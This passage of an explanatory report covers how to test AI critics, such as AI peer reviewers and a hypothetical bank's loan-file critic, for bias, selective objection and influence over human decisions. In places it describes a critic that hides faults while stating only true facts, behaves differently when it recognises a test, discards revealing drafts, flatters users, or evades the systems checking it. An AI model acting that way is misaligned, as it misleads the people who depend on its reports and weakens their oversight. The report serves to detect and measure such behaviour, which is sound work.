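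For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise their review after reading the feedback, but only 57% said they had done so. Those who revised mostly added explanations or examples, or clarified their wording. One described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions", which fits the small effect on scores in the experiment.

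Reviewers who did not revise their reviews often found the suggestions redundant or unhelpful, and one admitted that laziness might have been the reason. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they wrote better reviews to begin with or were less willing to take advice. The link between experience and revising could also be a coincidence, since it was the only significant one among several that the researchers tested.

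The survey is better evidence of why people used or ignored the feedback than of how many did. Its participants were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, and they were about twice as likely to report a revision as reviewers in the experiment were to make one. On average, they said the AI did not make them feel less responsible for their reviews, although people may not notice such a change in themselves.

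### Four people working from one AI critique

An AI that criticises the paper itself could have much more influence on the decision. It might prefer papers written by AI, which the next section covers, or make reviewers' opinions more alike. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. They propose two ways of separating these jobs. In the first, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people record what they agree with, what they disagree with and what it missed before they judge the paper. In the second, a person writes the critique, and an AI then gives the score that best fits it and checks the evidence.

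The researchers tried both methods on one borderline paper. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people, working from a single critique by ChatGPT, scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and two also chose to consult the paper.

The averages are similar, at 5.75 for the original reviewers and 5.25 for the new group, but the new scores are much closer together. The four people in the new group may have anchored on the critique, since they all read it first. The critique may instead have given them a better shared understanding of the paper, or they may already have had similar views.

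Chance is also a plausible explanation. If someone randomly split the eight scores into two groups of four, the new group would get neither the 3 nor the 8 about 21% of the time, leaving it with only 5s and 6s even if the critique had no effect. The study also used only one paper, so it cannot show what would happen with a clearly good or clearly bad one. Wang and colleagues claim only that their procedure is workable.

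Even if a larger study found the same pattern, closer agreement would not prove that the scores were more accurate. If the AI missed a serious flaw, all four reviewers might miss it too, and the conference would mistake their shared error for independent agreement. The original scores at least showed that the paper was controversial. A conference could preserve that information by having some reviewers assess each paper before they see the AI's critique.

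Another option is to give the criticism to the authors. In 2026, ICML, another large AI conference, offered authors AI feedback on their papers before peer review so they could correct mistakes and run further experiments. Reviewers then assess an improved paper without reading the AI's feedback.

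## Testing for selective objections and sabotage

An AI critic can favour some people over others without making any false objections. Suppose two mortgage brokers each send a bank 50 applications, and 30 from each broker contain a real flaw, such as an undeclared debt. Without the critic, the loan officers would approve all 100, but they refuse every application it flags. The critic flags all 30 flawed applications from Broker A but only 15 of the 30 from Broker B.

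| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50 | 50 |
| Applications with a real flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Flaws the critic reports | 30 | 15 |
| Share refused | 60% | 30% |
| Flawed applications approved | 0 | 15 |

This is selective objection, which means raising true faults in some cases and staying silent about equal faults in others. An officer who checks the critic's 45 objections will find them all correct. The critic also does well on the earlier formula, with a recovery rate of 75% and a disruption rate of zero. An even-handed critic that found 45 of the 60 flaws would have the same rates, but the bank would refuse about 45% of each broker's applications.

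The bank makes fewer errors with the selective critic than with no critic. But Broker A's customers are refused loans for faults that don't stop Broker B's customers from getting them, and all the bad loans the bank still makes come through Broker B. This difference between the brokers can't be seen from the size of a critic's total effect, which the next section measures.

The cause may be innocent. The critic's training may have included more files laid out like Broker A's, or the critic may detect a fault in Broker B's files that it fails to describe, as happened with OpenAI's summary critic. For decades, economists have studied people who object selectively on purpose.

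### Steering a judge with honest evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how much someone can influence a decision just by choosing what evidence to gather. In its main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses, but must by law report the full results honestly. The judge is perfectly rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

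With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. After a conclusive investigation, the judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can win more convictions with a weaker investigation, which never clears a guilty defendant but clears only 40 of the 70 innocent ones. It implicates the other 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty.

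| Investigation | Convicted, per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Conclusive | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge loses nothing by convicting and is assumed to do so. A slightly more accurate test would remove the need for this assumption and still lead to almost as many convictions. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

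The prosecutor has less influence when the judge requires more certainty. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure, the prosecutor could get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, for 33 convictions. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the share of guilty defendants divided by the certainty that the judge requires. A critic can therefore steer a bank's loan officers less if the bank tells them to refuse a loan only on strong evidence, but the officers will also approve more flawed applications when the evidence is moderate.

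A critic that pushed towards refusals could act much like the prosecutor. It might accurately report whether an applicant's income had changed in the past year, which is often true of bad applications but also of many good ones. It could then leave out a check of the tax return that would have cleared most of the good applicants.

### When silence gives the critic away

An older model, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), is more reassuring. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about it, so the salesman gains by showing any result better than the worst possible one. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant.

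The result changes if the buyer can take in only a few data points, because the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. This is a problem for a bank that follows the earlier advice to limit the length of a critic's comments. If a file has ten faults and the critic can mention only three, it has to choose which three the officer sees.

An AI critic meets only some of the conditions in these two models.

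| Condition | Does a typical AI critic meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Persuasion model** | |
| The sender chooses what to investigate | Yes, if its instructions are to look for any problem |
| The sender reports every result honestly | No, it can leave results out |
| The receiver knows how the sender designed the investigation | Rarely |
| **Disclosure model** | |
| The receiver can verify what the sender reports | Yes, if the objection cites a document |
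| The receiver can detect missing information | No |
| The receiver knows which way the sender leans | Usually not |

The critic does not meet two of the "persuasion" conditions, and both of them protect the judge, so a critic could in principle steer an officer further than the prosecutor steers the judge. It also does not meet the conditions that make silence informative in the disclosure model, so when it says nothing about a file, the officer cannot tell whether it found no fault or left one out. In the bank's earlier example, 876 of 1,000 files drew no objection and 846 of those were sound, so an officer who treated silence as a bad sign would refuse hundreds of good borrowers.

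People are also less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, unless they got repeated feedback. Loan officers get little feedback of this kind, because a bad loan may take years to fail.

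A bank can bring its critic closer to Milgrom's conditions with a fixed checklist. The critic would have to record a result for every item, such as "declared income matches the payslip on page 4", and software could reject a report with a blank. This takes away much of the critic's freedom to choose what to investigate. It also turns some omissions into false statements, because to hide a known mismatch the critic would have to record a match, which an auditor could check. The critic could still leave out faults that nobody thought to put on the checklist.

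### Do AI reviewers favour papers written by AI?

The clearest evidence of skew in AI critics comes from peer review, where the skew appears unintended. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write 100 more from the same keywords. An AI review system then scored all 200 papers, using three simulated reviewers who read each paper and discussed it with simulated authors. The system accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

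| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the paper on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

To test whether the AI papers were simply better, the researchers asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had rated the AI paper furthest ahead. People judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper better in 33.3%. With only 15 pairs, that preference could be due to chance. These were also the pairs where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated a paper, so the check does not show how often it overrates papers. Still, people did not share the AI reviewer's preference for the AI papers, even where it was strongest.

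A more serious problem with the AI papers is that the system that wrote them saved time by predicting the results of its experiments instead of running them. The AI reviewers accepted 78 papers whose findings were made up. A reviewer that reads only the text has little chance of noticing this, but it shows that a paper can be seriously wrong without drawing a fatal objection.

Style seems to explain part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had an AI reword 40% of the text in human papers without changing their content, one set's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording affects AI reviews when the research stays the same. Human papers with more negative words in the abstract, such as those about risks or bias, tended to score lower, though they may also have differed in other ways.

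A larger study of real reviews found much less favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts AI had helped to write. At ICLR, reviews written with AI help scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points for AI-assisted papers shrank to about 0.1 when the researchers compared the two kinds of review of the same paper, and this smaller difference could have been due to chance.

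Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general, and weak papers were more often AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest. A critic can therefore apply the same standard to every paper and still benefit one group. The pattern was stronger in reviews written entirely by GPT-4o, which almost always rated papers between 6 and 7, however good they were. Both studies can be right because Li and colleagues tested papers written entirely by AI, while most of the real AI-assisted papers in Sharma and colleagues' study had only some AI help.

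### A label can matter as much as the text

In a newer experiment, AI reviewers marked papers down for something they seemed to reward in Li and colleagues' simulation. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions in 23,652 reviews.

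Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research design made no significant difference. But every reviewer gave lower ratings when told that AI had done all the work, with average penalties from 0.2 to 4.1 points on a ten-point scale. Three of the six also gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had run the experiments while the authors checked each step. The AI reviewers may therefore favour text that resembles AI writing but mark down authors who say they used AI.

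That combination would reward authors who use AI and understate their use of it. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviews repeated authors' admitted limitations far more often than human reviews did. A lending critic that did the same would object more often to an applicant who explains a missed payment than to one who leaves it out.

The average penalty poorly predicted how many decisions would change. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers and checked how many accepted papers would be rejected if only their authors disclosed using an agent. They subtracted the number that would be rejected anyway if the same AI reviewed them again.

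| Reviewer | Average penalty | Extra accepted papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 | 18 points |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 points |
| Jev, expected rating | 0.44 | 77 points |

Jev is a model that gives a probability for each possible rating. The last two rows use the most likely rating and the expected rating from the same reviews. The most likely rating must be one of six levels, so a small shift often leaves it unchanged. The expected rating is an average that can take any value, and many papers were just above the cut-off, so even a small drop pushed them below it. No real review form uses such an average, but a bank that ranks applications by a critic's risk score would be doing something similar.

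These studies all measured ratings rather than the number of faults each review left out, so they are only indirect evidence of selective objection. They also found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal. Evaluations by AI developers have found that models instructed to undermine a task can sometimes do so without alerting the people or systems checking them.

### Planting flaws in files from both groups

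The bank can test for selective objection without knowing its cause. For example, it can take old files that officers have checked thoroughly, insert known flaws and count how many the critic reports in each broker's files. Both brokers' files should get the same flaws, since otherwise one broker's might get flaws that are harder to spot. The bank should also run clean copies to see whether the critic raises more false objections against one broker's files.

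Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used this method to compare AI reviewers, though not to look for favouritism. They inserted 357 errors of four types, ranging from subtle to blatant, into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Most of the systems tested raised few false alarms on the clean copies.

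Detection also varied by type of error. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. If a bank's critic had a similar gap, it could look like favouritism. Suppose Broker A's customers are mostly self-employed and make arithmetical mistakes in their accounts, while Broker B's customers tend to misdescribe their employment contracts. A critic that found 80% of the first kind of flaw and 18% of the second would report a much larger share of Broker A's flaws. Planting the same flaws in both groups' files would show that the critic is weak on contracts rather than biased in Broker B's favour.

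A critic might behave differently if it can recognise a test. The bank can make tests harder to recognise by mixing the test files into the normal queue and planting flaws copied from real mistakes. It then has to make sure that no officer acts on a test file.

### Changing only whom the objection would hurt

Another method uses matched pairs, which are two copies of a file that differ in one respect. The bank could take a flawed application from Broker A, replace the broker's name with Broker B's and give both versions to the critic. If the critic reports the flaw more often under one name, across many pairs, the name must be the reason. Leysen and colleagues used this design in an experiment that cost about $1,380, or six cents per review, so a bank could afford to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the critic.

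The critic may respond differently to the same document each time, which can hide a real difference between versions or create a false one. When Leysen and colleagues had AI models rate the same paper twice, the two ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The bank should therefore give the critic each version at least twice and check whether changing the name alters its responses more than repeating the same version does.

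A matched pair also tests only the difference that the bank thought of. If the critic responds to Broker B's style of writing cover letters, swapping the name will not reveal that. Other details in the file may also contradict the change. For a few papers in the disclosure experiment, the AI reviewers noticed that the new statement did not fit other statements about AI in the paper.

### How many cases a test needs

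Whether a test can detect a skew depends mostly on the size of the skew. Banks would usually want a significance level of 5%, which means that an even-handed critic has a 5% chance of failing the test by bad luck. A power of 80% means that the test has an 80% chance of catching a critic whose skew is as large as the bank assumed. If the critic objects to shares p₁ and p₂ of two separate groups, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

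n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The squared difference at the bottom means that halving the skew roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| Objection rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | about 42 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| 12% and 6% | about 360 |

The 50 applications from each broker are therefore just enough to detect the skew in the opening example. Planting a flaw in every test file makes the test more sensitive, because sound files no longer dilute the difference. The critic reported 100% of Broker A's flaws and 50% of Broker B's. For a gap that large, the formula gives only about 11 files per group, although it is not very accurate for samples this small.

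A skew of five percentage points is much harder to find. A test with 100 files per group would catch it only about 11% of the time, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the skew is absent. Yet if each broker sends the bank 10,000 applications, that skew adds 500 objections against one broker's customers.

Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of cases needed, because each file is compared with itself under a different name. Suppose the critic objects to 50% of files under one name and 45% under the other. If changing the name alters the result in only 7% of pairs (6% in one direction and 1% in the other), the bank needs about 220 pairs. If the critic is less consistent, and the result differs in 25% of pairs (15% and 10%), the bank needs about 780.

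Testing many groups creates the opposite problem of false alarms. If the bank compares 20 pairs of groups that the critic treats equally, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the comparisons are independent. Leysen and colleagues applied a stricter standard when they ran many comparisons at once. The bank could do the same, or retest any apparent skew on new files before it confronts the vendor.

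### Comparing objection rates in real files

The easiest test is to use the bank's own records to compare how often the critic objects to each group's files. But one group's files may contain more flaws. If 60% of Broker A's applications contain a flaw and only 30% of Broker B's do, an excellent critic will object at the same rates as the selective critic did. The apparent bonus for AI-assisted papers in Sharma and colleagues' study shows how comparing raw averages can mislead in this way.

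To tell these cases apart, the bank has to check files that drew no objection. In the opening example, Broker A has 20 such files, none of them flawed, and Broker B has 35, of which 15 are flawed. If an officer fully reviewed ten of Broker B's at random, they would find about four flawed files on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 1,000. If the officer checked only the objections, they would find all 45 correct and the critic would pass.

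Ten files are enough here only because flaws are so common. In the bank's ordinary lending, about 3% of the files without an objection contain an error, so the bank would need to review hundreds from each group to compare them.

### Adding a second critic

A bank can reduce the work of reviewing those files by running a second critic over them. Suppose the second critic finds 70% of the flaws in each broker's files. It would report about 10 of the 15 flaws that the first critic did not report in Broker B's files, and nothing new in Broker A's. The bank could use that imbalance to decide where to look, and officers could confirm each flaw in the documents. The second critic should not see the first one's comments, since it might agree with them.

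In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model's greater ability rather than from the difference between the two models.

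The shared mistakes described earlier also limit what a second critic adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For ten judges, this gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, share more errors than other models do.

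These studies measured wrong verdicts rather than missing objections, but a shared preference would cause the same problem. If two critics favour polished prose, they will miss the same faults in well-written applications, so the bank should still have officers review some files that neither critic flagged.

### Can a hostile critic still be useful?

There is a good argument that a critic can be useful without good intentions, provided that people can check its objections. A true objection helps the bank whatever the critic's reason for raising it, and the officer can reject an invented one. Even the selective critic in the opening example saved the bank from 45 bad loans. When people can check objections, a hostile critic does harm mainly by withholding them, which leaves the bank no worse off than it would have been without a critic.

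That last step assumes that officers search a file just as carefully when the critic is silent. The earlier experiments with radiologists and software developers suggest they may not. Suppose the officers would have found 6 of Broker B's 15 unreported flaws on their own, but they stop looking because the critic raised no objection. The critic's silence has then caused 6 bad loans, even though every statement it made was true.

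Checking also does little about objections that are true but trivial. If officers need five minutes to answer each one, a critic that raises four trivial points about every application from Broker A adds 20 minutes to each file. Broker A's customers will wait longer for a decision even if officers reject every point. The earlier requirement that the critic explain how each objection affects the decision would limit such objections, and the bank can compare waiting times across brokers as well as refusals.

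Running the critic repeatedly can sometimes reveal faults it left out, which checking its objections cannot do. A language model's answers vary, so a critic that usually conceals a fault may occasionally mention it. If it does so in 1% of its reviews, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 reviews of the same file will mention it. At Leysen and colleagues' cost per review, that many would come to about $17, which is trivial for a large business loan but too much to spend on every small one. Someone also has to check all the false objections those reviews produce. The method fails if the critic never mentions the fault, or if it can read its own drafts and discard the revealing ones before the bank sees them.

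None of the statistical tests would catch a critic that withheld an objection to a single important loan. One omission leaves no pattern in the objection rates, and flaws planted in other files would not prompt the critic to repeat it. For its largest loans, a bank would do better to have an officer review the whole file without seeing the critic's report.

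## Measuring how much the critic changes decisions

A critic that passes every test for skew might still change almost no decisions, or almost every decision it objects to. To measure the critic's influence, a bank has to compare decisions made with it and without it. Vendors more often report the adoption rate (the share of suggestions people carry out), precision (the share of objections that are true) or user satisfaction, none of which measures influence.

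### Why the usual figures fail

A critic can have a high adoption rate without changing any decisions. Suppose officers adopt 90 of one critic's 100 suggestions about the wording of their notes. Its adoption rate is 90%, but no decision has changed. Another critic makes 100 objections to loans, and the officers accept ten, each of which reverses a decision. That critic has changed ten decisions with an adoption rate of 10%.

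The adoption rate also misses indirect effects, such as when developers in Zhong and colleagues' data fixed a reported problem in their own way. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) notes that a suggestion may only inspire a developer's own solution, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that comments with no immediate result can still lead to later improvements. The rate also misses decisions that change because the critic made no suggestion, such as when an officer stops searching a file because the critic raised no objection.

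Precision doesn't detect selective objection. The critic that reported only half of one broker's flaws had perfect precision, because everything it reported was true. Officer satisfaction doesn't detect either problem, because officers may like a critic that tidies their notes and lets them finish early, and they can't complain about faults they never heard of.

### Hiding the critic at random

A better method is to run the critic on every file but show its comments on a randomly chosen half. The two halves should then contain similar applications, so if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, showing the comments caused the difference.

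*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with this design in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail, a deposit. A scoring formula based mainly on criminal history recommends one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases, but the researchers could calculate it for all of them. The table uses the paper's counts.

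| Cases in which the judge required cash bail | Tool hidden | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |

The judge became harsher where the tool recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release. These two shifts almost cancelled out, which is why the first row suggests that the tool had no influence. But agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

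A bank can split its files in the same way if it stores the comments it hides. It can also measure the effect of the critic's silence by taking the files where the critic had no objection and comparing officers' errors when they could see that result with their errors when they couldn't. When comments are hidden, the screen should state that the critic is switched off, since an officer could mistake a blank space for approval. Officers may still read meaning into that message, as clinicians in an earlier experiment seemed to do when an AI stated that it had no view.

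Some of the hidden comments will be right, so hiding them would leave some mistakes uncorrected. The bank could instead hold comments back only until the officer has recorded a decision, then have a second officer check any objections before the decision takes effect. It would compare the first officers' decisions to measure the critic's effect, and applicants would still benefit from the critic.

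### How many reversals can equal totals hide?

A reversal is a decision that comes out differently because of the critic. Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applications with the critic hidden and 600 of another 1,000 with it shown. If officers could decide the same 1,000 applications both ways, any of these results would be consistent with those approval counts.

| | No influence | Some influence | Greatest possible influence |
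|---|---|---|---|
| Approved both ways | 600 | 540 | 200 |
| Approval becomes refusal | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Refusal becomes approval | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Refused both ways | 400 | 340 | 0 |

The critic might have changed no decisions or as many as 800. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that a randomised comparison cannot settle the number however much data it includes, except in extreme cases such as when one of the outcomes is certain. It can only give a range. If a is the approval rate with the critic hidden and b is the rate with it shown, the share of all applications in which an approval becomes a refusal is:

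at least max(a − b, 0) and at most min(a, 1 − b)

If both rates are 60%, the range is 0% to 40%. Adding b − a gives the share of cases in which a refusal becomes an approval, which is the same here because a and b are equal.

Splitting the applications by facts known beforehand can narrow the range. Suppose officers approve 95% of 500 straightforward applications and 25% of the other 500, with or without the critic. Then at most 50 of the straightforward decisions and 250 of the others can be reversals, so the maximum falls from 800 to 300.

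In the Wisconsin data, splitting the cases by the tool's recommendation raises the minimum share of decisions it changed instead. Based on the overall totals, the tool could have reversed as few as 0.4% of decisions. But decisions shifted in opposite directions in the two groups, so the tool must have changed at least about 5%, before allowing for sampling error. The maximum is still about 51%, so the researchers can show that the tool had some influence but not how much.

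### Counting wrong refusals that nobody can see

The bank also needs to know whether the critic's changes improved decisions, but it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment partly solves this. Both halves should contain about the same number of applicants who would repay, so if officers approve 15 fewer of these applicants when they see the critic's output, they must be refusing about 15 more of them.

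| Per 1,000 applications | Critic hidden | Critic shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 525 | −15 |
| Approved and not repaid | 60 | 22 | −38 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | Unknown | Unknown | +15 |

The critic prevents 38 bad loans and causes 15 more wrong refusals, so errors fall by 23. The reduction was the same in the earlier example, from 100 errors to 77, but here the bank can calculate it without knowing either total or which 15 applicants it wrongly refused.

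The method assumes that the critic affects repayment only through the decision to approve or refuse. That assumption would fail if an officer responded to an objection by setting a higher interest rate or telling the applicant to pay off another debt first. The bank also has to wait to see whether the loans are repaid. In the Wisconsin court, the tool did not significantly change the judge's error rate. An error meant either releasing someone who then committed a new crime or requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one.

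### Recording first judgements

If officers record a decision before they see the comments, the bank can see each reversal. Some officers would change their minds on a second look anyway, so the bank needs a comparison group here too. After each first decision is recorded, it could show officers the comments on a random half of the files and ask them to reconsider the other half without comments. If they reverse 8% of decisions with the comments and 1% without, the comments account for about seven percentage points. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had no such group, so it could not separate the AI's effect from ordinary inconsistency.

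Recording first judgements also leaves less to check. If a decision didn't change, the comments can't have improved or worsened it, so independent reviewers need to assess only the reversals, which in the bank's example are 77 of the 1,000 files. The reviewers should see both decisions without knowing which came first.

The estimate is also more precise, because each decision is compared with an earlier one on the same file. With 1,000 files, the estimated reduction of 23 errors has a margin of error of about 17. With 1,000 hidden files and 1,000 shown ones but no first judgements, the margin is about 25, so the bank couldn't rule out that the critic had no effect.

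But recording a first judgement can make people reluctant to change it, as it seemed to with the veterinary radiologists. If the bank plans to show the critic's comments from the start in daily use, a trial that records first judgements may therefore underestimate the critic's influence. It also can't measure the critic's effect on the first judgement.

### Measuring how far an officer moves

For decisions that are numbers, such as the size of a loan, researchers often use the weight of advice:

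weight of advice = (final − first) / (advised − first)

Suppose an officer would lend an applicant $60,000, the critic argues for $40,000 and the officer settles on $50,000. The weight is (50 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.5, so the officer moved halfway to the critic's figure. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.3 as a common average. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates in which family doctors averaged about 0.54.

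*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the critic suggests $59,000 and the officer goes down from $60,000 to $57,000, the weight is 3. If the critic suggests $60,000, the same as the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. An officer who reacts against the advice and raises the loan gets a negative weight. Researchers often replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit, which can hide how strongly people reacted.

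Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. If half the officers ignore the critic and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if every officer moved halfway towards its advice. But when half the officers copy the critic, it effectively sets half of the loans. Himmelstein and Budescu's model separates people who decline advice, adopt it or compromise.

*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes using regression instead of the ratio. Regression estimates from many decisions at once how much the final figures depend on the officers' first estimates and on the advice, so it doesn't divide by zero when a first estimate equals the advice. The two influences are hard to separate if the first estimates and the advice usually agree, which is likely when the officer and the critic read the same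 documents.

The main limitation for a critic is that many objections don't include an alternative. "The bonus appears twice" is useful, but it gives no advised figure to put in the formula. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) partly solves this for advice that only rules out some answers, by measuring movement towards the closest belief that fits the advice. By the same logic, if the critic says that the loan should be no more than $50,000, an officer who goes from $60,000 to $55,000 has moved halfway. This doesn't work for an objection that only reports a fault, because it gives no target.

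The weight of advice is also a poor fit for loan decisions, since an officer can't move partway between approving and refusing. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) distinguishes numerical estimates from choices among categories in the same way. The bank could ask officers to estimate the chance of default before and after reading the comments, but an officer may lower that estimate a lot without changing the decision.

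### Which measures of reliance suit a critic?

Research on reliance (how far people follow an AI's advice) offers better measures for yes-or-no decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measuring how often people change their first answer to match the AI's (the switch fraction) and comparing results with and without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Relative AI reliance is how often people with a wrong first answer accept correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people with a right first answer reject wrong advice.

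The table applies these measures to the bank's example, in which the critic raises 70 true objections and 54 false ones.

| Measure | Bank's result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 77 of 124 objections accepted (62%) | Whether the changes were right |
| Relative AI reliance | 50 of 70 true objections accepted (71%) | Faults the critic did not report |
| Relative self-reliance | 27 of 54 false objections rejected (50%) | How often the critic is wrong |
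| Results with and without AI | 77 errors instead of 100 | Reversals that cancel out |

The second and third measures together suit a critic best, because they show whether officers can tell true objections from false ones. Officers who accept 71% of true objections and 50% of false ones can do this to some extent. If they accepted 71% of both, they would be doing no better than accepting objections at random.

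The first three measures don't cover the 876 files where the critic raised no objection. In these files the first decision and the advice agree, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that nobody can infer reliance in such cases. The bank can learn about them only by comparing hidden and shown files.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying it. Suppose an officer wrongly approves a loan, the critic doesn't object, and the officer then notices the mistake. Under one scheme, this is appropriate reliance. Under another, it is beneficial under-reliance, and the third doesn't classify it. A bank should therefore report the counts themselves, so that readers don't need to know which definition it used.

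### Could the critic manipulate officers?

To detect manipulation, the bank has to measure what the critic writes separately from what officers do, because the two can point in opposite directions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found this in a 1,500-person experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and support what they already think.

Each person faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, to talk to an ordinary chatbot, or to talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

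The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than having no AI.

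So if a bank counted how many of its critic's comments favoured refusal, it wouldn't know whether the critic made officers refuse more loans. User ratings were more informative in this experiment than the earlier criticism of satisfaction might suggest, because people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Ratings may be less informative about a critic that omits faults, because an omitted fault is harder to notice than flattery.

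The bank could adapt the three-group design to test how far a manipulated critic could steer its officers. Officers would decide closed files with no critic, with the normal critic, or with one secretly instructed to push for refusals while stating only true facts. If approvals fell by two percentage points with the normal critic and by 15 with the manipulated one, the bank would know that tampering could do serious damage even if the critic said nothing false. The bank should tell the officers afterwards, and allow for the chance that they take less care over closed files than live ones.

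### When to randomise whole teams

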